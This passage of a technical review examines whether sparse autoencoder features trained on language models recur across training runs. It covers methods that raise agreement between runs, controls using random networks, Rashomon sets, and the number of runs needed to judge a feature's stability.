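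The study also reports that the penalty doubled the success rate of steering, from 6.3% for the ordinary SAE (57 of 900 attempts) to 13.0% for the regularised one (72 of 555). For each SAE, the study sampled 300 surviving features and had a language model describe them. It then added each feature's decoder vector to the activations of Pythia-70M while Pythia wrote text from three prompts. An attempt succeeded if GPT-5.1 judged the text more closely related to the feature's description than text written without steering.

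The totals differ because 115 of the 300 regularised features had no valid description, and the study left them out. If we count them as failures, the regularised SAE succeeded in 72 of 900 attempts, or 8.0%. Chance could easily produce the difference between that and 6.3%. This count is pessimistic, since some of those features might have steered the model towards something nobody had described. But a researcher who picks a surviving feature at random can't rely on a doubled success rate.

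### Aligning the encoder with the decoder

Aligned training, the method of Brzozowski and Chung, has the opposite effect on dead features. They noticed that in ordinary SAEs, the inner product between a feature's encoder row and its decoder vector tends to be close to either 1 or 0. Features with a value near 0 were harder to interpret and less likely to have a match in another SAE. To keep the product at 1, aligned training computes the encoder row $e_i$ from a freely trained vector $a_i$ and the decoder vector $w_i$:

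$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i\cdot w_i}{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}\,w_i$$

The value 1 comes from the case of a single active feature. If the activation is exactly $w_i$ and there are no offsets, the feature's score is $e_i \cdot w_i$, and the reconstruction is exact only if that score is 1.

For standard SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, aligned training improved reconstruction at a given sparsity. At the smallest dictionary size, it also reduced dead features from about 20% to almost none. Forcing the encoder row and decoder vector to be identical also reduces dead features but worsens reconstruction.

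There is less evidence on agreement. Brzozowski and Chung plot the average nearest-neighbour similarity of SAEs with about 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B. The aligned runs are more similar throughout training, but the paper doesn't report the size of the improvement as a number. Some of it may come from having fewer dead features, because a feature that never activates gets little training and so is unlikely to match one in another run. Comparing only the active features would show whether it does.

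The constraint removes less freedom than Brzozowski and Chung suggest. They attribute the improvement to the loss of a rotational freedom that allowed runs to reach different but equally valid dictionaries. On Gemma-2-2B, however, each encoder row has 2,304 entries, and the constraint fixes the row along only one direction while leaving the decoder free. It would have no effect on the circle from the previous section, where the encoder and decoder vectors are identical and have length one, so every rotation already satisfies the constraint. Aligned training may prevent runs from ending up with badly formed features, but it can't determine which of several equally good dictionaries a run reaches.

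The paper's only downstream evidence is its SCR scores, which favour aligned training on Pythia and are mixed on Gemma. Given Chanin's findings, these scores are weak evidence either way.

### Pooling features that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues train individual SAEs as usual, then select among their features. They go through the features of all the runs one by one and add a feature to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every feature already there is below 0.7. Plain ensembling, by contrast, would combine the SAEs' dictionaries with duplicates included. They then estimate how often each pooled feature appears across the runs, use the 16,384 most common ones to initialise a new SAE, and train it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

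The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. A modest number of source runs was enough to remove most of the unstable features. An SAE built from the least common features did much worse, and after the same amount of training it still performed worse than one started from random weights.

A rough calculation shows how pooling can make a dictionary more stable without losing anything. About half the features in each of the original GPT-2 runs were stable, and around 40% were intermediate. If a run finds each intermediate feature with a probability of about 0.6, it misses some 40% of those that exist. The pool should therefore contain about 8,000 stable features and 11,000 intermediate ones, more than enough to fill a dictionary of 16,384 without any unstable features. Pooling replaces unstable features, which hardly any other run would find, with useful ones that a single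 run missed.

On SAEBench, the pooled SAE scored 0.850 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.818 for an ordinary SAE, a difference of twice Chanin's threshold. Sparse probing with one feature improved from 0.656 to 0.673, which is within the noise. SCR and TPP fell slightly.

The main drawback is the extra computation, since every pooled SAE needs several ordinary runs first. The selected features are also stable only before their final training, during which some drifted towards directions that recur less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as evidence that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

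They measured how often the pooled features appear in ordinary runs, but didn't compare two pooled dictionaries built from separate sets of runs. That comparison would be a straightforward test of whether pooling produces a reproducible dictionary. The two dictionaries should share nearly all their stable features and differ mainly in the intermediate ones close to the cut-off.

### Does agreement trade off against reconstruction?

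Song and colleagues see no strong trade-off between agreement and reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, however, they found a clear one. All the SAEs in this selection had 16,384 features:

| Design | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
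| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The standard SAE was by far the most stable but explained the least variance. Giving a TopK SAE more active features improved reconstruction but made it less stable. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$, was more stable than TopK with the same number of active features but explained less variance.

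JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, are a partial exception. They explained as much variance as TopK and had only a third as many unstable features, but they were less sparse, with 93 active features compared with 80 for TopK. In this comparison, no design beat TopK on agreement while matching it on both reconstruction and sparsity.

The ranking of designs doesn't seem to generalize. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found that standard SAEs agreed least of the designs they tried. The two studies used different models, measures and training procedures, and neither shows which of these differences affected the ranking. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that a particular design is inherently stable, or that stability requires giving up a particular amount of reconstruction accuracy.

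Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the loss itself. The usual squared error is dominated by directions in which the activations vary a lot, which may leave features in other directions poorly determined. They gave those other directions more weight with the loss

$$r^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r$$

where $r$ is the reconstruction error, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, $\lambda$ is a small constant, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the usual loss) to 1. Raising $\alpha$ reduced the share of unstable features but substantially lowered explained variance. Some of that fall is inevitable, because explained variance still uses the ordinary squared error, which the SAE no longer minimises.

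The near-identifiability theorem's bounds on disagreement shrink as reconstruction error falls, so we would expect agreement and reconstruction to improve together. With the five-step encoder, they did on synthetic data but not on Pythia. This may be because an SAE that reconstructs real activations better does so partly by covering directions that the data determine only weakly, where runs can differ. The drift of pooled features during their final training fits this explanation.

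A pooled dictionary can have both high agreement and good reconstruction, so the activations themselves don't force a trade-off between the two. As Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that a single run can achieve both. Aligned training is the best candidate because it reportedly improves both. Researchers would need to confirm this by comparing aligned and ordinary SAEs at equal sparsity, counting only the features that are active in each.

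## Does enforced agreement reflect the model or a convention?

When several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, a training rule can make runs agree by favouring one of them, even though nothing in the activations makes that dictionary better than the others. This is the arbitrary-selection objection to enforcing consistency. It applies only to agreement that the training method produces, so we need evidence that can distinguish this from agreement that comes from the network.

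### A shared seed

The most extreme way to enforce agreement is to use the same random seed and the same data in the same order for every run. Every run would then end with the same weights, and PW-MCC would be 1. Researchers could usefully reuse each other's labels, but a good dictionary and a useless one would both score 1, so the score would carry no information about the network.

A shared seed can also produce agreement between SAEs that differ in other ways. In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and think the matches probably depend on this.

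An SAE can reconstruct activations well while its decoder vectors are still close to their random starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU SAE whose explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder vectors had barely turned. After 10%, their cosine similarity with their starting directions was still around 0.8. If two SAEs start from the same vectors and each drifts this far in unrelated directions, their matching vectors will have a cosine similarity of about $0.8^2 = 0.64$, even if the layers they were trained on have nothing in common. Fully trained SAEs may have moved further.

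Some of the matches between layers may still be real, since each layer adds its output to the stream it receives. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that features with a close match in the next layer were mostly stable. Stable features reappear in SAEs trained from other seeds, so shared starting weights can't explain those matches. Retraining one Gemma layer's SAE from a new seed would show how many of the Gemma Scope matches remain.

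*Ablating Archetypes* tested how much of the agreement between archetypal SAEs comes from their shared start. An archetypal SAE builds its decoder vectors from weighted averages of cluster centres in the activations, and in the original comparison every run started with the centres themselves as its dictionary. For comparison, the study gave the same start to ordinary TopK SAEs:

| Design | Starting dictionary | Agreement, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M | Agreement, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 |
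|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| TopK | Shared | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

Agreement here is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching. Ordinary SAEs with the shared start agreed more than archetypal ones and reconstructed better. The study also trained archetypal SAEs from random starts, and the archetypal constraint slowed convergence. Over 50 million tokens, the average nearest-neighbour distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between two archetypal runs fell from 0.88 to 0.35, while for ordinary TopK runs it fell to 0.17.

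Cluster centres are a less arbitrary starting point than random vectors because they depend on the activations. But the clustering algorithm has its own random seed, so researchers would have to repeat the clustering with other seeds and samples to find out whether the activations determine the centres.

It can be hard to tell when a dictionary that runs agree on reflects a convention rather than the model. One of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines never trains its decoder, so if everyone used the same random decoder, PW-MCC would be 1. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the better version of this baseline explained 57% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE. But its best single feature detected a concept with an average accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE, and the difference was not statistically significant.

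### Rotation in factor analysis

Statisticians have long faced a similar problem. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The result is unique, apart from the sign of each direction, unless two components have equal variance.

A method can give a unique result without recovering the causes of the data. Suppose two independent causes, each with variance 1, move the data along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). PCA returns (0.89, 0.45), which lies halfway between the causes, and (0.45, −0.89). Everyone who runs PCA on these data gets the same two vectors, so their PW-MCC is 1, but the average similarity to the true directions is only 0.67. The components agree because PCA requires them to be perpendicular, even though the causes aren't.

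Factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors, leaves a choice open. It models the data as $\Lambda f$ plus noise, where the factors $f$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1. For any rotation $R$,

$$\Lambda f = (\Lambda R)(R^{\top} f)$$

so the rotated factors fit just as well. If the factors are normally distributed, the rotated ones have exactly the same distribution, and no amount of data can identify the originals. Researchers often settle the matter with varimax, a rule that looks for a rotation in which most values are close to zero and a few are large. This makes the result easier to read, but the conventional view was that it couldn't reveal the true factors.

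*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) shows that PCA followed by varimax estimates the true factors if they are leptokurtic, which roughly means that they are usually near zero and occasionally large. Sparse factors meet this condition, and researchers can check it in the data.

A calculation shows why this works. Take two independent factors, each zero on 90% of inputs and otherwise $\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$ with equal probability. Each has variance 1 and an average fourth power of 10. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each new factor is an equal mixture of the two, and the average fourth power drops to 6.5. Varimax looks for rotations with high fourth powers, so it selects the original factors. For normally distributed factors the average is 3 at every rotation, so varimax's choice reflects only noise in the sample. Even with suitable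 factors, success also depends on the number of samples and factors, as Han (2022) shows in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*.

The same rule can therefore recover causes in one dataset and impose a convention on another. On the evenly covered circle from an earlier section, the average fourth power is the same at every angle, so any rotation varimax selected would be a convention.

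### Two explanations of one activation

Ties can also occur within a single dictionary. Suppose it contains $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3 = f_2 - \alpha f_1$, leaving aside the length of the third vector. Then

$$f_1 + f_2 = (1+\alpha)\,f_1 + f_3$$

The choosing problem arises because both sides use two features and give the same activation, so neither sparsity nor reconstruction error favours one code over the other. If $f_2$ and $f_3$ have different labels, the two codes explain the same activation differently.

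Using whichever code the encoder produces doesn't solve the problem, since another encoder trained for the same dictionary might produce a different one. We could prefer the code with the smaller sum of activations, which is the first of the two when $\alpha$ is positive. But we would then need a reason to use the sum rather than, say, the sum of squares.

*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes judging SAEs by description length instead of sparsity. Description length is the number of bits needed to communicate a code. Naming a feature that is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so rare features take more bits to name than common ones. Unusual activation strengths also take more bits to state than typical ones.

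Description length can settle ties that a penalty on activation strength can't. In the four-vector example from the section on theorems, $a + b$ and $c + e$ gave the same activation, with every feature at strength 1. If $a$ and $b$ are each active on one input in 64, and $c$ and $e$ on one in 1,024, naming the first pair takes 12 bits and naming the second takes 20, so $a + b$ is favoured as the shorter description.

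This rule has a rationale apart from agreement, because a shorter description at the same accuracy captures more of the regularity in the data. It still allows arbitrary choices. The frequencies come from the codes themselves, so an encoder that always chose $c + e$ would make those two features more common and therefore shorter to describe. Researchers must also choose how precisely to record the activations. The shortest description of the activations need not match the units the network computes with.

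On the evenly covered circle, every rotation of the dictionary has the same description length, so the rule does not choose between them. This is an advantage, because nothing in the data favours one rotation over another. A penalty on disagreement between runs would select one anyway.

A tie-breaking rule counts as inference if it recovers the causes under a testable assumption about the data, as varimax does for leptokurtic factors. Without such an assumption, it is a convention. Conventions help people share labels or compare results, but they don't support a claim that the chosen vectors are the network's own.

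### Agreement that nobody imposed

Ordinary SAE training doesn't reward agreement with other runs, so agreement may reveal something about the network. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of TopK SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights. On the trained GPT-2, a large share of features remained stable over a wide range of cosine thresholds. On the random one, the stable share collapsed, leaving most features unstable. Automatic explanation scores didn't reliably reveal this difference, since features from the random network could still score well.

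The high explanation scores fit the results of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The paper compared Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with randomised copies, most of which matched the mean and variance of the trained weights. The scores for trained and random networks were closest in the larger models. They dropped to about chance only when each token got a new random vector every time it occurred.

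A transformer with random weights preserves some of its input's structure, because the same token always enters as the same vector. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, which made them easy to describe. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues' runs all used the same text, SAE design and order of activations. If any of these were enough to make features stable, the features of the random GPT-2 control should have been stable too. The stable features must therefore depend on something GPT-2 learned.

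A feature's stability doesn't show that GPT-2 uses it as a unit. If GPT-2 had learned an evenly covered circle, the arbitrarily rotated vectors describing it would also count as stable and pass this control. The control may also exaggerate the difference between GPT-2 and the random network. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but each of these SAEs had only 16,384 features. If the random network mainly has one direction per token, a dictionary of that size can't include them all, and different runs may cover different tokens. Repeating the control with larger dictionaries would show whether this matters.

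### When agreement becomes the target

Agreement between runs may lose its value as evidence once a method optimises for it. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a feature reflecting learned structure reappears in another run, and $p_0$ the same probability for an arbitrary feature. A match multiplies the odds that a feature reflects learned structure by $p_1/p_0$.

With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_0 = 0.05$, for example, a match multiplies the odds by 18. If a penalty raises both probabilities to 0.95, average agreement rises but a match no longer changes the odds. If a better training method raises only $p_1$ to 0.95, the factor becomes 19. PW-MCC rises in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

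Training SAEs on a random network estimates $p_0$, although features that reflect the text rather than anything the network learned can raise the estimate. Gerasimov and colleagues ran this control on ordinary TopK SAEs, but not on their pooled ones. No one seems to have published the same control for SAEs trained for consistency, so we don't know whether agreement produced by the methods in the previous section is as informative as ordinary agreement.

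Enforced agreement is more likely to reflect a convention with some methods than with others. The penalty that Marks and colleagues use rewards agreement directly, so agreement among autoencoders trained together is no longer evidence that their features reflect the model. Aligned training has no such reward, and Brzozowski and Chung started their runs from different seeds, so a shared start can't explain their result. However, the constraint in aligned training could still push all runs towards the same arbitrary solution.

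Pooling relies on unforced agreement between independent runs. However, selecting features by how often they recur can make them look more stable than they are. A feature with a 50% chance of appearing in any given run has about a 6% chance of appearing in four runs out of four. Among 8,000 such features, about 500 would look perfectly stable.

### Agreement across different data

Peng and colleagues offer a criterion that doesn't rely on repeated seeds. If a network builds its activations from fixed atomic features, SAEs trained on two different collections of text should share the features that are common in both. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections, including one made up only of Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. For each pair of collections, between 26% and 59% of decoder vectors had a match above 0.7. With PCA, the share was at most 15%, and the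 median was 1%.

PCA gives the same answer every time on the same data, so it would look better than any SAE in a test that varies only the seed. But it loses nearly all of that agreement when the data change. SAE features persist much more often, which is evidence that they are not just a convention applied to one dataset.

The runs need to differ in both data and starting weights. Wang and colleagues tested ordered SAEs on different texts but kept the starting weights the same. Peng and colleagues compare SAEs with PCA, not with SAEs trained on an untrained embedding model, so some of the overlap could come from regularities in language that any network would preserve. Checking whether features persist across datasets is therefore a useful additional test, but it doesn't replace the random-network control.

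Peng and colleagues also show that decoder directions can be the wrong thing to compare. Suppose feature $j$ is active only when its parent $i$ is active, as "dog" implies "animal". For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

Both sides give the same activation and use the same features on every input. But if the two directions are perpendicular, the cosine between the two versions of the "dog" vector is only 0.71 when $\lambda = 1$ and 0.45 when $\lambda = 2$. This would lower PW-MCC even though the "dog" feature activates on the same inputs in both dictionaries. A rule that fixed $\lambda$ would raise PW-MCC without changing those inputs. The convention is therefore harmless for labelling, but it could matter for steering, which uses the direction itself.

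### Tests for a method that raises agreement

Researchers should measure agreement between runs that had no influence on each other. If a method trains five SAEs together, they can train a second group of five from new seeds and compare SAEs across the two groups. If it pools features into one dictionary, they can test those features on runs that didn't contribute to the pool. Plotting the distance between runs throughout training would show whether they converged or started out close together. Subtracting the mean activation before measuring agreement also helps. In *Ablating Archetypes*, cluster centres on Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another before this subtraction and almost zero after it. Without the subtraction, any design that keeps decoder vectors close to data points can look more consistent than it is.

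The same method should then be run on a randomised copy of the network, with an ordinary SAE as the baseline on both networks. If agreement rises on the trained network but stays low on the random one, the method probably makes learned structure easier to find. If agreement rises similarly on both, that would suggest the method mostly imposes a convention. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* kept the trained token embeddings in one randomised copy. Doing the same here would help separate structure in the embeddings from structure in later layers.

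A method should also recover known features better, since runs can agree on the wrong ones. On synthetic data, GT-MCC should rise along with PW-MCC, including when features are correlated. For real networks, researchers can use labelled concepts. Peng and colleagues tested whether single features could detect word beginnings, places and species in held-out examples. Average recovery was best in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features. But Korznikov and colleagues warn that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that match a concept by chance. The comparison therefore needs an SAE of the same size with a frozen random decoder as a baseline.

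Causal tests need this baseline too. In RAVEL, a benchmark for editing facts, researchers replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the country in the model's answer to Japan but leaves other facts alone, such as the language people speak in Paris. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72, and SAEs with fixed random decoders scored 0.55 to 0.56. But SAEs whose decoder vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions scored 0.73. Matching an ordinary SAE on this test therefore doesn't show that a consistent SAE's features are meaningful. A more specific test would mask the features that become stable only under the new method. If this damages the model's predictions about as much as masking ordinary stable features that are active equally often, the method has probably made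 useful features easier to reproduce.

Finally, a method shouldn't raise average agreement by dropping rare features. This is easy to do because unstable features tend to be rare. Researchers can check for it by fixing a list of rare features before training and counting how many each SAE recovers. Averaging only over the features that remain active would hide the loss. The synthetic data from Korznikov and colleagues would work for this check because its features range in frequency from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. For a real network, the list could contain labelled concepts that rarely occur in the training text.

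## Reporting results across several dictionaries

Researchers who see no good reason to prefer one dictionary can keep several and report how much each result depends on the choice. The simplest option is to publish one dictionary and list the probability that each feature reappears in another run. If the individual features in a group change between dictionaries but span the same subspace, researchers can report the subspace instead. They can also train dictionaries of several sizes and note which features persist. The most demanding option is to repeat the whole analysis in every dictionary and report only the conclusions that hold in all of them.

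A subspace has to be small to be informative. It is useful to know that a network represents the days of the week in one plane. But the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied in GPT-2 fill about 450 of its 768 dimensions, which is too many to be very informative.

Reporting only the features that recur across dictionary sizes can also leave a short list. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025), features in early layers hardly depended on dictionary size. In other layers, features from smaller SAEs had an average best-match cosine of about 0.90 in larger ones, but only 55–65% passed a stricter test of recovery, so reporting only those would leave out more than a third of the smaller dictionary.

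### Rashomon sets

Statisticians have the same problem with predictive models, because many models can fit a dataset almost equally well while relying on different variables. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the idea into a method. They define a Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model. For each model $f$ in the set, they measure how much it relies on a variable:

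$$\mathrm{MR}(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with the variable scrambled}}{\text{expected loss of } f}$$

Scrambling gives each case the variable's value from another, randomly chosen case. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling the variable doubles the model's loss. The result is a range from the lowest ratio to the highest in the set of good models. If the lowest is well above 1, every good model relies on the variable, and if the highest is close to 1, none does. A wide range means the variable's importance depends on which good model the analyst fit.

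Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They couldn't inspect COMPAS, so they examined a broad class of models that predicted its scores well. They concluded that race and sex were probably not the dominant factors in those scores. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one well-performing model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

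Finding the whole Rashomon set is rarely possible, and Fisher and colleagues describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) found the whole set for small decision trees in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. With ten yes-or-no variables and a depth of at most four, there are more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ possible trees, but their algorithm can rule out most of them in large batches. One analysis of the COMPAS data with a 15% margin still left $10^{12}$ trees. Xin and colleagues also tried random forests and a Bayesian method, which both generate many trees, but found that neither sampled the Rashomon set effectively.

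### The equivalent for SAEs

For SAEs, we can fix the activations, the dictionary size and the sparsity, and let $L(S)$ be the reconstruction error of an SAE $S$ on held-out activations. The Rashomon set is then

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\,S : L(S) \le (1+\epsilon)\,L(S_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\}$$

where $S_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the best SAE found so far. For any quantity $Q$ that an analysis measures, the result to report is the range from the smallest to the largest $Q(S)$ in the set.

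The quantity $Q$ has to refer to something that all the dictionaries share, such as a labelled concept, a subspace or the network's output. A variable such as age is available to every predictive model, but feature 4,012 of one SAE may not exist in another.

For example, the four perpendicular decoder vectors for the evenly covered circle in an earlier section reconstruct every point exactly at any rotation, so all the rotations belong to the set even when $\epsilon = 0$. Suppose the network's output depends only on the horizontal coordinate. At the point (1, 0), if the nearest decoder vector is at an angle $\theta$ to the horizontal, its feature has activation $\cos\theta$ and contributes $\cos^2\theta$ to that coordinate. Removing this feature eliminates the whole effect when $\theta = 0$, but only half of it when $\theta = 45°$. Removing all four features eliminates the whole effect at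 any rotation.

A researcher might conclude from one dictionary that a single feature controls the output, and from another that two features share control equally. Across dictionaries, the result for the nearest feature ranges from 0.5 to 1, while the result for the plane is always 1, so only the finding about the plane does not depend on the choice of dictionary.

The margin $\epsilon$ has no accepted value. In the comparison of SAE designs on GPT-2, a TopK SAE with 64 active features left 10.8% of the variance unexplained. A JumpReLU SAE of similar sparsity left 11.6%, about 7% more, and a standard SAE left 16.7%, about 55% more. A margin of 10% would include the JumpReLU SAE and exclude the standard one, so the choice of margin also determines which designs have to agree.

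Training from different seeds only samples the set of good dictionaries. It produces those that the training method tends to reach, so the range across runs may be narrower than the range across all good dictionaries. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that, even for predictive models, it remains unclear how different sources of randomness in training contribute to the effect.

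### How many runs are enough?

Two or three runs can give a stable average score for a whole dictionary, as Song and colleagues found, but they reveal little about any particular feature. Gerasimov and colleagues treat each of the $N$ other runs as an independent trial. If the feature reappears in $X$ of them, the estimate is $\hat p = X/N$. A standard 95% confidence interval for this kind of estimate, the Wilson interval, is

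$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Some examples:

| Reappears in | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 runs | 1.00 | 0.34–1.00 |
| 2 of 3 runs | 0.67 | 0.21–0.94 |
| 3 of 3 runs | 1.00 | 0.44–1.00 |
| 18 of 20 runs | 0.90 | 0.70–0.97 |
| 20 of 20 runs | 1.00 | 0.84–1.00 |
| 91 of 95 runs | 0.96 | 0.90–0.98 |
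| 95 of 95 runs | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |

A feature that matches in both of two other runs could easily recur only half the time, since a feature that does so would match in both runs one time in four. Twenty runs are enough to distinguish a feature that usually recurs from one that rarely does, but not to establish that a feature meets the 95% threshold for stability, because the lower end of the interval doesn't exceed 0.95 until the feature has reappeared in 73 runs out of 73.

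The interval reflects only variation across random seeds. If every run used the same text in the same order, the estimate doesn't measure how often the feature would reappear in runs trained on other text.

If a claim depends on three features, each with an independent 0.9 chance of reappearing in a new dictionary, the chance that all three reappear is only 0.73. But the claim might still hold in a dictionary that represents the same thing with different features. Repeating the whole analysis in each dictionary, including the choice of features, directly measures how often the claim holds.

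If researchers reported only the claims that hold in every dictionary, those who tested more dictionaries would have less to report. A claim with a 95% chance of holding in any one dictionary has only a 36% chance of holding in all of 20. It is better to publish the count, such as 19 out of 20, with its interval.

### Do conclusions survive when features don't?

*PhysSAE* covers physics networks for six equations, with three networks per equation and three SAEs per network. Matched SAE features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, when random directions would score about 0.25. Only 1–2% of matched pairs were above 0.7, so the runs had few individual features in common.

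This is unsurprising because the codes were hardly sparse. Each SAE had 512 features for 128-dimensional activations, with roughly 77 to 141 features active at a time. The spark condition needs at least twice as many dimensions as active features, so no dictionary could meet it.

To test causal effects, the study finds the feature whose activations correlate best with a physical concept, such as the position of a shock wave. It subtracts that feature's contribution from the network's hidden state, then measures the share of the problem's domain in space and time that accounts for 80% of the change in the output. A small share means the feature's effect is localised. For the heat equation, the average share was 0.17, compared with 0.70 when the study removed principal components instead.

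*PhysSAE* concludes that this localisation is a property of the network and not of a particular SAE. However, it compared separately trained networks, and its published algorithm uses only the first of each network's three SAEs in the interventions. A small spread would still have been indirect evidence, since every network had its own SAE, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The text gives a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, while the table it cites lists values from 0.11 to 0.33. The table's values also include differences between concepts, so they don't isolate the variation between networks. Repeating the interventions with the two unused SAEs would test the claim with little extra work.

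A positive result would still need a control. *PhysSAE* also removed features that were about as active as the chosen ones but not selected for matching a concept. On average, their effects were slightly more localised than those of the chosen features. Localisation might therefore be stable across dictionaries only because most SAE features have localised effects, and it would then reveal little about how the network represents shock waves.

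*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* provides broader evidence that SAEs can perform similarly without sharing features. Its SAEs trained on 5 million tokens shared very few features with those trained on 500 million, yet they reconstructed activations nearly as well, and their best single features detected concepts about as accurately. Success at removing unwanted knowledge from the model was less robust, and varied widely with the amount of data, the SAE design and the sparsity.

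These runs used different amounts of data and may not have been independent. In two of the study's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs, such as feature 1507 with feature 1507. That would be extremely unlikely by chance among thousands of features, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. If so, independent runs might share even fewer features.

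The scores also describe how well an SAE works as a tool. Two SAEs can detect a concept equally well but lead researchers to different accounts of how the model uses it, so similar scores are a weak reason to trust a circuit found in only one of them. Similarly, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports in an appendix that SAE training is robust to a change of seed, but comparing training results from two seeds can't establish that the same features recur.

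Requiring explanations to agree may leave us with little. Besides listing the circuits in their XOR network, Méloux and colleagues searched for places where the network might implement either of two candidate algorithms. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. These explanations predict the same outputs but differ on the steps in between. What they have in common is little more than the fact that the network computes XOR, which we already knew.

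When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their networks from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, which may rule out many alternative explanations, but the study tested only tiny networks. Méloux and colleagues also point out that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour.

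None of this directly tests whether an analysis reaches the same conclusions with different SAEs. A direct test would repeat a complete analysis with each of several SAEs of similar quality, all trained on the same network.

### Predicting stability from a single run

It may be possible to identify most unstable features without training many SAEs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M from three seeds. They called a feature stable if it had a match above 0.7 in both other runs and unstable if it had none in either. They then tested whether a simple classifier could distinguish the two groups using six statistics from a single run, including how often a feature activates, how strongly it activates, and how much reconstruction worsens without it.

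The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869, so it ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. Activation frequency alone scored 0.610. Neighbour crowding was the best single statistic, at 0.816. It is the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

Crowded features were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected a crowded region to leave runs more freedom to choose different vectors. One possible explanation is that a crowded region makes it easy to find some vector above the threshold, even if it isn't the same feature. To check this, they compared the features' activations. Matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between a feature and its second-best match was almost zero. On a finely tiled circle, the second-best match would be active on many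 of the same inputs, so tiling is unlikely to explain most of these matches.

The savings depend on whether researchers can reuse the classifier. Trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M and 0.819 on Pythia-410M, nearly as high as classifiers trained on those models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model, but only 0.414, worse than guessing, without rescaling. It also did worse on SAEs trained for much longer than those in its training data. With 256 active features, most of the dictionary was dead, and even a newly trained classifier scored only 0.708.

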